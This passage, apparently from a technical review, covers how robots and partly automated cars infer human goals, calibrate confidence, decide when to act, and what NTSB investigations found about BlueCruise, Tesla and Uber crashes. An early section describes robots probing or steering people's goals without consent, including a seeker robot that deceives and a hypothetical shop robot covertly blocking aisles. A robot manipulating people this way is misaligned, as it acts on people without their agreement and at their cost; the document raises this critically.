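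The objection is that people can't decline a probe they haven't noticed, the way they can decline to answer a question. The robot may also put learning ahead of helping. If it leaves a useful job undone to see what someone does next, that person gets less help. In the cooking experiments, the score for changing the robot's belief had ten times the weight of the score for suiting many goals, although the two may not be on the same scale.

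Probing may change the goal. If the robot has already fetched yogurt and a glass, someone who had wanted pancakes may settle for a parfait because it is now easier. The robot would then record its prediction as correct. This effect could not appear in the simulations, because the simulated cooks never changed their plans in response to the robot. Some researchers deliberately try to influence what people want, for instance by guiding them towards safer goals. This requires a stronger justification than finding out what they already want.

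Ghose and colleagues also used critical decision points in a game of hide-and-seek, where a person had reason to hide the goal. A researcher steered one robot along a secret route while another robot tried to catch it. The seeker let itself be seen, which drove the hider towards a place where the possible routes diverged. It then moved out of view so that the hider would continue as if unwatched. Over 30 runs, the seeker caught the hider in an average of 27 steps, 24 fewer than by simply chasing it.

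Deception is fair in a game that both sides have agreed to, but a robot could use the same method in a shop. It could block an aisle to see which shelf a customer turns to, then stay out of sight while it watches. The customer hasn't agreed to this and may gain nothing from it.

One practical test of a probing action is whether the robot would take it even if it could learn nothing from it. Fetching a spoon that both dishes need passes this test, but blocking an aisle doesn't. A designer could allow some exceptions by limiting how long a probe may delay the person, and could tell people beforehand that the robot learns from their choices. People should also be able to turn probing off, and the robot would then have to ask or wait.

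## How can one tell whether goal recognition is reliable enough to act on?

How reliable goal recognition needs to be depends on the action the robot will take. A recogniser that is wrong one time in ten may be good enough for fetching spoons but far too unreliable for moving knives. A developer has to find out how often the recogniser is wrong, whether its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, and how badly a mistake would affect the person.

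### What the usual measures hide

Many studies report accuracy after the recogniser has seen a certain share of the task, such as 30% of a reach. This makes long and short tasks comparable, but a robot can't tell what share of an unfinished task it has seen. Averages also hide differences between actors. The landmark recogniser described earlier, for example, was much less reliable when it had to succeed on every plan for a goal instead of one.

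Other studies report when the recogniser made its first correct guess and its last wrong one. Suppose a cook makes pancakes in ten steps, and two recognisers guess the dish after each step. One is wrong after steps 2 and 9, the other after steps 1 and 2. Both are right 80% of the time. The one that is wrong after step 9 makes its first correct guess two steps earlier than the other, but its late error could send the robot for the wrong ingredient. An early correct guess may also be luck, since a coin toss between two dishes is right half the time. The last wrong guess is a better sign of stability, but nobody can identify it until the task is over.

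Calibration measures whether the recogniser's confidence is justified. When a well-calibrated recogniser gives a goal a probability of 80%, it is right 80% of the time. To check this, a developer counts how many of the predictions made with about 80% confidence were correct. Fifty predictions give a rough answer, because even a perfectly calibrated recogniser would usually get 35 to 45 right. An overall calibration check can also hide differences between people. If the recogniser is right 85% of the time with nine cooks and 35% of the time with a tenth, its average is 80% even though it is usually wrong about the tenth cook.

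Waiting time, collisions and extra steps matter more directly to the people involved, but they also depend on things other than recognition. In the gift-wrapping experiment, the method that prevented collisions was also the slowest, so reporting only its collisions or only its time would have been misleading.

### When the more accurate recogniser does more harm

Suppose a robot hands parts to a worker. The right part saves 5 seconds, and the wrong one wastes 60 because the worker has to undo a step. The robot acts whenever its recogniser's confidence is at least 95%. The table compares two invented recognisers over 100 occasions.

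| | Bold recogniser | Cautious recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 90 | 80 |
| Times the robot acts | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong parts delivered | 10 | 1 |
| Time saved by right parts | 450 seconds | 295 seconds |
| Time lost to wrong parts | 600 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Overall effect | 150 seconds lost | 235 seconds saved |

One recogniser is always 99% confident, so the robot acts on all ten of its mistakes. Another makes 20 mistakes, but its confidence is only about 50% in 19 of them, so the robot waits in those cases.

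Correcting the bold recogniser's confidence to 90% would make it calibrated, but the robot would then never act, so it would neither harm nor help anyone. The cautious recogniser is useful because its confidence separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

### A rule for acting

Let *p* be the probability that an action will help, *B* the benefit if it does and *H* the harm if it doesn't. Acting is better than doing nothing, on average, if

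$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

In the parts example, the threshold is 60/65, or about 92%. The bold recogniser is right only 90% of the time, so acting on all its guesses loses time.

The probability in the rule is the chance that the action will be useful, not the chance that a particular goal is correct. If oatmeal and a parfait each have a probability of 40% and both need a spoon, fetching one has an 80% chance of being useful, even though it is unclear which dish it is for. Suppose fetching a needed spoon saves 10 seconds and putting away an unwanted one takes 5 seconds. The threshold is then 5/(10 + 5), or 33%, so the robot should fetch the spoon because 80% is above it.

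Moving a blade to where the person seems to want it might save the same 10 seconds, but a mistake could cut their hand. If the designer counts that harm as 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold for acting is 99.9%. Showing with 95% confidence that a recogniser is wrong less than once in 1,000 trials would take about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The table experiment with virtual barriers recorded only 96 reaches per layout.

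The rule also assumes that the developer knows *p* and *H*. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more cautious test for physical risks. The robot predicts how far each action would stay within a safety limit, and acts only if a pessimistic prediction still leaves a margin. For contact force, the margin is 1 minus the ratio of the force to the limit. If the limit is 150 newtons and the robot expects 90, the expected margin is 0.4. But if there is a 5% chance that the force will exceed 160 newtons, the pessimistic margin is about −0.07, and the robot should choose another action or a prepared fallback, such as stopping.

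This works only if the pessimistic predictions are calibrated. In 200 test trials, the actual margin should fall below the 5% bound at most about ten times. Pagliarani and colleagues also recommend testing robots with noisy sensors, blocked views and conditions outside their training data, and checking that the robots become less cautious again once the uncertainty is gone.

### When a person departs from the model

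A robot's predictions can be well calibrated in past trials and still be wrong when a person starts doing something its model can't explain. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with confidence-aware prediction. The robot treats β, the number that sets how strongly costs influence a person's choices, as a measure of how well its model currently fits. After each of the person's movements, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about β. When β is probably low, the robot forecasts a wider range of movements and keeps more distance.

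Suppose a person can step straight towards a known goal or to either side, and a sidestep costs one unit more. The robot assigns a 99% probability to a β of 10 and 1% to a β of 0.05, at which the person moves almost at random. It therefore forecasts a 0.3% chance of a step to the left. The person then steps left to avoid a spill that the robot can't see. Because this step was so unlikely with a β of 10, the probability of that value drops from 99% to about 1%, and the forecast chance of another step to the left rises to 32%. If the robot's limit on collision risk is 1%, it could have moved into the space on the left before the person's sidestep, but not after it. The person must take five steps in a row straight ahead before the higher β is again more likely than the lower one.

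Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them beside a simulated drone. They compared a drone that updated β with one that kept it at 10 and one that kept it at 0.05. All three performed similarly when people walked straight to a known goal. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the updating drone stayed farther away from them and still reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a place that wasn't on the drone's list, all three kept similar distances from them, but the updating drone was several seconds faster.

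The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, so the results don't show how the method affects someone who moves out of the drone's way. The planner also accepts any path whose riskiest moment is below 1% risk. A path with ten moments of 0.9% risk would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. Frequent replanning reduces this problem because the drone doesn't have to finish a path that has become dangerous.

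Whether a robot avoids a crash can depend on how soon it detects that someone isn't behaving as predicted. In a scenario from *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a car crosses a junction at 21 metres per second while another car pulls out early. The prediction program predicts that the second car will stay still because the cars around it do. If the first car updates its confidence in the predictions, it detects the possible collision 47.8 metres before the stop line, which leaves about 2.3 seconds. Without the updates, it detects the possible collision 5.83 metres before the line, less than 0.3 seconds away, and crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

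Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that earlier robots had to move slowly because their forecasts took so long, and dealt with at most two people. The paper's system simulates many possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor, producing 125 forecasts a second. It was demonstrated on a robot moving among several people.

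### Safety limits that ignore the goal

A robot also needs limits on speed, force and distance that stay the same whatever goal it infers. If it were allowed to move faster whenever it was confident that a person's hand was going elsewhere, one wrong inference would both send the arm towards the hand and remove the speed limit that protects the person.

Goal inference can safely make a robot slower or more distant than its safety limits require, but it shouldn't relax those limits. Suppose the recogniser is confidently wrong once in 200 reaches, and a separate distance monitor misses a hand once in 10,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide once in two million reaches. They won't be independent if both systems use the same camera and something blocks its view. If the robot ignores the monitor whenever the recogniser is confident, the person is unprotected once in 200 reaches.

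But the limits can't replace good planning. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that if a safety system steps in only at the last moment, it may act abruptly or have no safe movement left. Limits that are too strict can also prevent useful contact, such as handing someone a tool.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the revision includes the requirements for collaborative robots that were previously in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. That specification, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), is still in ISO's catalogue, marked for revision. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists three types of collaboration: guiding the robot by hand, monitoring speed and separation, and limiting power and force. None of them requires the robot to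 know what the person is trying to do.

The US version of the standard uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot" (Wiley Industry News, *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*, 2025). The change makes sense because an arm that is safe holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a blade. The first part of the international standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes household, service and medical robots, so it wouldn't cover a robot in someone's kitchen.

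### Searching for failures automatically

Experiments with people cover few arrangements of objects and few ways of steering the robot. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) therefore uses a program to search for situations in which shared autonomy fails. It tests hindsight optimisation, which averages over possible goals, with a simulated user who steers a robot arm towards one of two or three bottles.

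The program used MAP-Elites, the search method that Tung and colleagues later used for kitchen layouts. It sorted scenarios by features such as the distance between the bottles and how far the user strayed from a straight path. For each combination of feature values, it kept the scenario in which the robot took longest, up to a limit of 10 seconds. With two bottles and 10,000 scenarios per run, it found examples for 63% of the combinations of these two features, compared with 48% for random sampling and 39% for a standard optimiser that looked for the worst cases.

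Some failures were unsurprising, such as the robot going to the wrong bottle when the steering was erratic and the bottles stood close together. But the robot also failed when the user steered almost perfectly and one bottle stood directly behind the other. It stopped at the front bottle and stayed there while the user kept steering towards the one behind.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the robot's cost function, which dropped sharply near any bottle, so the robot overestimated how likely it was that the user wanted the nearest one. The simulated user also pushed more gently when the hand was close to the next point on the planned path, so the robot's pull could cancel the push. For example, if the user pushes forward at 2 centimetres per second and the robot pulls back at the same speed, the hand stays still. Pushing as hard as possible freed the hand, but a real user would have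 to strain against the robot's pull. Removing the drop in cost near the bottles also solved the problem.

The researchers reproduced some of the failures on a real robot with a joystick. They also confirmed that blending two safe commands can steer the arm into an obstacle. The search shows which failures are possible, but not how often they would happen, because it looked for bad cases and used a simulated user. A developer could use the search to choose which arrangements to test with people.

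### How accurate a model of people has to be

No model covers everything a person might do. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a model needs to be most accurate about the behaviour that most affects the safety, performance and satisfaction of the people involved. In the tea-making experiment, the robot needed a good model of how people interpret its movements, but not of how they move their own arms, which a robot that hands over dishes does need to predict.

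One can use the rule for acting to check whether the recogniser's errors would change what the robot does. Suppose the recogniser reports 80% confidence when it is right 70% of the time. If the threshold for fetching a spoon is 33%, the error makes no difference, because both figures are above it. But if another action has a threshold of 75%, the robot will act when it should wait.

A model can also fail by predicting that people behave better than they do. Markkula and Dogar give the example of a model in which drivers never react late or brake too hard. It might describe most driving well, but an automated car that relied on it wouldn't leave enough room for real drivers. They add that one can't tell from a model trained on data which kinds of behaviour matter most, and suggest removing parts of a model to see which removals change the outcome. Their paper presents an argument rather than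 an experiment, so they don't specify how accurate any particular robot's model should be.

### Measuring overreliance

A robot's mistakes do more harm if the person doesn't stop them. Overreliance means relying on a system more than its abilities justify, such as by accepting a wrong answer or letting a robot continue with the wrong action. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, not a feeling. A questionnaire about trust can't measure it, because someone may distrust a system but still follow it to save time.

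Most experiments ask people to make a decision, show them a computer's advice and let them change their minds. Counting how often people agree with the advice or switch to it isn't enough, because those who agree may have reached the same answer on their own, and switching is sensible when the advice is right.

Suppose the advice is wrong 20 times. In 15 of these cases the person was right at first, but in 6 of those 15 they switched to the wrong answer. In the other 5 cases, the person started and stayed wrong. One common measure counts all 11 wrong final answers, which gives an overreliance rate of 55%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition that counts only the correct answers people switched away from, which gives 6 out of 15, or 40%.

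*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on computer advice and found no agreed measure of whether people relied on it appropriately. Twenty tested novices, so the results may not apply to experienced workers, and seven used simulated AI. Methods that made people think before accepting advice tended to reduce overreliance, but showing how uncertain the system was had no clear effect. A robot that displays its confidence may therefore not make people more careful.

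These measures are hard to apply to a robot arm, because the person has no separate moment to make a first decision. Researchers can instead plant mistakes, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest for language models, and count how many of them people stop. They also need to count how often people interrupt correct actions, since someone who stopped every movement would never overrely on the robot but would get no help from it. In the experiment with coloured shapes, people missed fewer of the more competent robot's mistakes but interfered more often with its correct placements.

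## How safely do drivers and partly automated cars share the driving?

Drivers tend to pay less attention when a car does part of the driving, and the systems that monitor them can fail to detect this. US investigators have found that overreliance on the automation contributed to several crashes, some of them fatal. The crash figures that manufacturers report are too incomplete to show whether partly automated cars are safer than similar cars driven by hand.

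### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and step in when needed, even if the car gives no warning. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car monitors the road. The driver may read or watch a film, but has to take over when the car requests it. At Level 4 and above, the car has to reach a safe state even if nobody takes over.

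Nearly all the automated systems that US consumers can buy are Level 2, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. They include Tesla's Full Self-Driving and Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, though they are still responsible for noticing a stopped car ahead.

### What the car and the driver infer about each other

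A Level 2 car has to infer whether its driver is paying attention and which manoeuvre they intend. The driver has to know what the car is doing and what it won't do.

The simplest attention sensor detects whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel, but not where they are looking. A camera gives more direct evidence of attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the camera in BlueCruise. It sits on the steering column, and software assigns the driver's gaze to zones such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell, counting only the windscreen as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for 5 continuous seconds, the car warns them.

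A car can use Bayes' rule, like the robot in the kitchen, to infer which manoeuvre the driver intends. In an example with invented figures, drivers change lanes in 5% of ten-second periods. They check the side mirror in 60% of the periods with a lane change and 10% of those without. A mirror check then raises the probability of a lane change from 5% to 24%. If the driver also pushes the wheel towards that lane, the probability rises to 82%, assuming that push is 14 times as likely when the driver intends to change lanes as when they don't. The car could then stop steering back towards the middle of its lane. After the mirror check alone, it should keep steering, because the driver is probably just looking at the traffic. In hands-free driving, the car gets no evidence from the wheel until the driver takes hold of it.

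Predicting what a partly automated car will do is harder for the driver than it looks. In the Ford cars that the NTSB examined, the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, doesn't slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph (105 km/h). Ford chose this limit because the sensors might register a sign or bridge as a stopped car, making the car brake for no reason. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving. A driver may therefore have watched the car slow down behind many queues, and reasonably expect it to do the same for a broken-down car. The owner's manual warns that the system isn't designed to avoid crashes, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph limit.

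Drivers can also lose track of which mode the car is in (mode confusion). BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-on mode, and it switches to hands-on automatically if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* (Jacobs) describes tests that Ford ran before launching BlueCruise. In an early trial with General Motors' competing system, Super Cruise, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system switched off, and a quarter thought the car could steer itself without lane markings.

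According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, Ford says it then improved its displays and messages and has seen no sign of confusion among customers since the launch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, has received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise. A driver's report doesn't establish what went wrong, but with so many reports it is hard to believe that no drivers were confused.

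### From warning to stable control

At Level 3, a takeover begins when the car detects something ahead that it can't handle, such as missing lane markings, and warns the driver. The driver has to notice the warning, look up, work out what is happening and decide what to do. They also have to put down anything they are holding and return their hands and feet to the controls before they can steer or brake. The time budget is the time between the warning and the point where the automation reaches its limit.

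*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the warning and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. The driver may not have stable control by then. The car may still be swerving, and the driver may not have seen a lorry in the next lane.

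*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Drivers needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had little reason to hurry. The table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one factor within a study.

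| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the warning (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A visual task with both hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

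Putting a phone down seems to delay drivers in taking over more than looking at a screen does. Age had no consistent effect, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

The overall average probably understates how long an unprepared driver needs. In 92 of the studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, and practice makes people faster. The averages also left out anyone who never responded.

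Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from its data. It is plausible that people respond faster on the road, since a driver in a simulator can't get hurt and may feel less urgency. But the comparison doesn't prove this, because the drivers, warnings and situations also differed.

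Traffic also affects how quickly drivers take over from the car. In one simulator experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were about as fast. In another experiment, where people were reading beforehand, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61.

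An average takeover time gives little information about the drivers most at risk. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 9% of drivers would need more than 5 seconds to make their first move, and 2% would need more than 7.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

A driver who swerves 1.5 seconds after the warning without looking has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly after 4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which people with little time or a demanding task responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Researchers can measure the quality of a takeover by how close the car came to a collision or how sharply it accelerated sideways. A warning that indicates where the hazard is doesn't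 make people faster on average, but it might help them respond better.

Zhang and colleagues analysed only the time, and they caution against using their results to decide how much time is safe. One earlier review they cite considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate.

Drivers may also take a very early warning for a false alarm and decide not to respond. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long the driver will need to respond and add a buffer. If the car predicted 3 seconds for someone watching the road and 5 for someone holding a phone, and added 4 seconds to each, it would warn them 7 and 9 seconds ahead. At 120 km/h, the car travels 300 metres in 9 seconds, so it would have to detect the problem from that far away. The approach is still a proposal, and it depends on the car judging the driver's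 state correctly.

### Two crashes in which nobody took over

A Level 2 car can fail without requesting a takeover. The NTSB investigated two crashes from early 2024 in which a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at 75 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Another car had just swerved around the Honda. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, alternating with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car didn't warn him because any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted its 5-second timer. Its software rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence.

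The driver had looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. The car warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and he looked away again after each warning.

In Philadelphia, the Ford was doing about 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. Its monitoring system recorded the Ford's driver as looking through the windscreen. A photograph the car took 2 seconds before the crash showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in an identical model and had him look at a phone at the top of the wheel. The system consistently classified him as looking at the road.

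The NTSB concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to both drivers' distraction. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending when Newsday reported on it.

Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but didn't activate. Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems of this kind to identify a stationary car reliably at high speed in the dark. The cruise control was also designed to ignore stationary cars at these speeds, so the driver was the only remaining safeguard.

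### What the investigations have led to

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. In March 2026, it recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring that detects repeated short distractions and phones in the driver's line of sight. It also called for new Level 2 cars to record how their automation was operating and to notify the manufacturer of crashes. NHTSA had dropped a plan in 2025 to consider requiring such records. The NTSB (2026) informed the US transport secretary of its findings in a letter of 14 April. NHTSA's own investigation of BlueCruise was still under way when The Wall Street Journal reported on it.

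The NTSB had reached similar conclusions about Autopilot, Tesla's earlier Level 2 system. Before a crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes but detected force on the steering wheel for only 25 seconds in total. Before another crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways to check that drivers were engaged. It now rates five of their responses acceptable and the sixth unacceptable.

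NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving since 2024 because the system may not detect when sun glare, fog or dust obscures its cameras' view. In the nine crashes under review, it warned the driver either immediately before the crash or not at all. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla changed the software after one of these crashes killed a pedestrian, but the change would have affected only three of the nine. NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall.

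Not every crash in a car with such a system is a failure of the automation. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). NHTSA is also investigating the crash.

### How people use partial automation on ordinary trips

The NTSB cites several naturalistic studies of everyday driving in which drivers used phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, with Level 2 automation than when driving manually. In one study of systems that require hands on the wheel, drivers received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles (5 km) on average.

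The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. These owners reported doing more non-driving activities than the others did. Owners of all three makes thought such activities were safer with the system on than when driving by hand.

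People also seem to become more distracted as the automation improves. Research on successive systems from the same manufacturer found that drivers did considerably more unrelated to driving when the newer system steered for longer without interruption. If a new version failed half as often but its drivers were twice as likely to miss a failure, the number of missed failures would stay the same. Seeing a hazard isn't always enough either, since some drivers in an experiment the NTSB cites saw one coming but expected the car to deal with it.

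### Are partly automated cars safer?

Ford says that customers have driven more than half a billion miles with BlueCruise, and that its technology is safer than driving without it if drivers pay attention. That condition leaves out the main problem, because the naturalistic studies suggest that the system itself makes drivers pay less attention.

The types of road can also distort the comparison. Suppose cars crash four times per million miles in towns and once per million miles on motorways, whether or not the automation is on. If 90% of automated miles are on motorways, the automated crash rate is 1.3 per million miles. If manual miles are split equally between towns and motorways, the manual rate is 2.5. The automation would appear to prevent almost half of crashes, even though it had no effect. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on selected motorways, so a comparison with all driving would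 favour it in this way. A fair test would compare the same model on the same roads at similar times, with the system on and off. It would also need to count crashes that happen just after the driver takes over.

Fatal crashes are too rare to show quickly how safely drivers and partly automated cars share the driving. The Wall Street Journal counts three fatal crashes in which Ford's system may have been on. If all three happened in 500 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 0.1 to 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

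The official count isn't complete either. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents with Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Much of the difference may come from how manufacturers find out about incidents. Tesla usually learned of them from data its cars transmitted, but Ford's cars didn't transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum. These figures therefore can't be used to rank manufacturers by safety.

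### Which designs help

Regulators and testers have focused on stricter attention warnings. The table compares the BlueCruise version involved in the two crashes with the criteria of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety.

| | BlueCruise in the two crashes | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Warning for one long look away | After 5 seconds | After 3 seconds |
| Warning for repeated short looks away | None | After a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
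| Look at the road needed to restart the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds (for repeated short looks) |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver's total of 14 to 20 seconds would have exceeded the limit for repeated looks. But two warnings had already failed to keep his eyes on the road, so another might have failed too. A camera also can't detect whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about it. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, so it may eventually become clear whether they reduce crashes.

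Another approach is to keep the driver involved in steering. Some systems let the driver adjust the car's position with little force and without switching the automation off, much as the shared-control robots combine two commands. The car stays less precisely centred in its lane, and research cited by the NTSB found that this made drivers more engaged. This approach can only work if drivers keep their hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allows small steering corrections, but neither driver was steering before the crashes.

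Clearer displays can reduce mode confusion, and Ford changed its displays after the early tests. But clearer displays alone are unlikely to be enough, because the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system did not contribute to either crash. Good ratings don't guarantee safe use. The IIHS and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, though they disagreed about some other cars.

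The NTSB sees a benefit in restricting hands-free BlueCruise to mapped motorways, because the restriction doesn't depend on drivers following the manual. Yet both crashes happened on such roads. Ford also allowed hands-free driving in roadworks and let drivers switch off emergency braking. Its optional speed-limit control could be set to allow 20 mph over the limit. A car has about 2.6 times as much kinetic energy at 72 mph as at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that at the lower speed, the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to warn its driver in time or reduce the impact. Limiting the maximum speed to what the emergency braking can handle would address this. US rules will require more capable emergency braking in new cars from 2029.

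If the driver ignores every warning, BlueCruise slows to 6 mph (10 km/h), or stops if it can't detect the lane markings. This could help someone who has fallen ill, but it didn't activate in San Antonio because the driver kept glancing at the road. It can also create a new danger, because a car stopped in a motorway lane at night is the same kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit. A safer system would have to be able to reach the hard shoulder.

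## How well do driverless vehicles work with people outside them?

A driverless taxi has to deal with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers by itself or with help from a remote worker. Cars run by Waymo, the leading US operator, crash less often per mile than human drivers. But they have also blocked ambulances and driven past stopped school buses, and most of those incidents don't appear in crash statistics.

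### Predicting what a pedestrian will do

The car is the observer, and everyone else on the road is an actor. The software usually classifies each actor first, for example as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and then considers the goals that actor might have. A pedestrian might cross, wait at the kerb or walk on, and a driver might turn, change lanes or go straight ahead. For each goal, the software generates one or more possible paths with probabilities, and it repeats the calculation many times a second.

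Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a woman is walking along the pavement 30 metres ahead. In this example, which uses invented figures, the car starts with a 10% probability that she will cross at once, 20% that she wants to cross but will wait, and 70% that she will walk on. She then turns towards the road. People who are about to cross do this 60% of the time, people who intend to wait 50% of the time, and people who are walking on 5% of the time. Bayes' rule changes the three probabilities to 31%, 51% and 18%.

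Her next move also depends on what the car does. If the car keeps its speed, most people who were about to cross will notice it and stop. If 5% of them don't, the chance that she steps in front of the car is 5% of 31%, or about 1.5%. If the car slows down, she will probably take this as an invitation to cross. If everyone who wanted to cross at once does so, along with 80% of those who were going to wait, the chance that she crosses is 72%, but the car is ready to stop.

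A program that predicted her path without considering the car's own plan would miss this difference. The car might slow down, predict from her hesitation that she isn't crossing, and speed up just as she steps out.

The rule from the robot examples for when to act applies here too. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as the delay from slowing down, the car should slow down whenever this prevents a collision risk of more than 0.01%, and 1.5% is far above that. The car can't wait long for better evidence. Braking comfortably, at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop, so it has one second left to decide. If it waits two seconds, it has to brake twice as hard.

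### The 2018 crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the car's software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

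| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
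| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without them, it couldn't detect her steady movement across the road. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would eventually follow its lane, so every new label led to another wrong prediction.

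The software also gave pedestrians a goal only if they were near a marked crossing. Elsewhere, it could still predict from someone's movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. At 2.1 seconds before impact, the software still predicted that a cyclist would ride along the next lane. By the time it predicted a collision, it could no longer stop the car within the limits.

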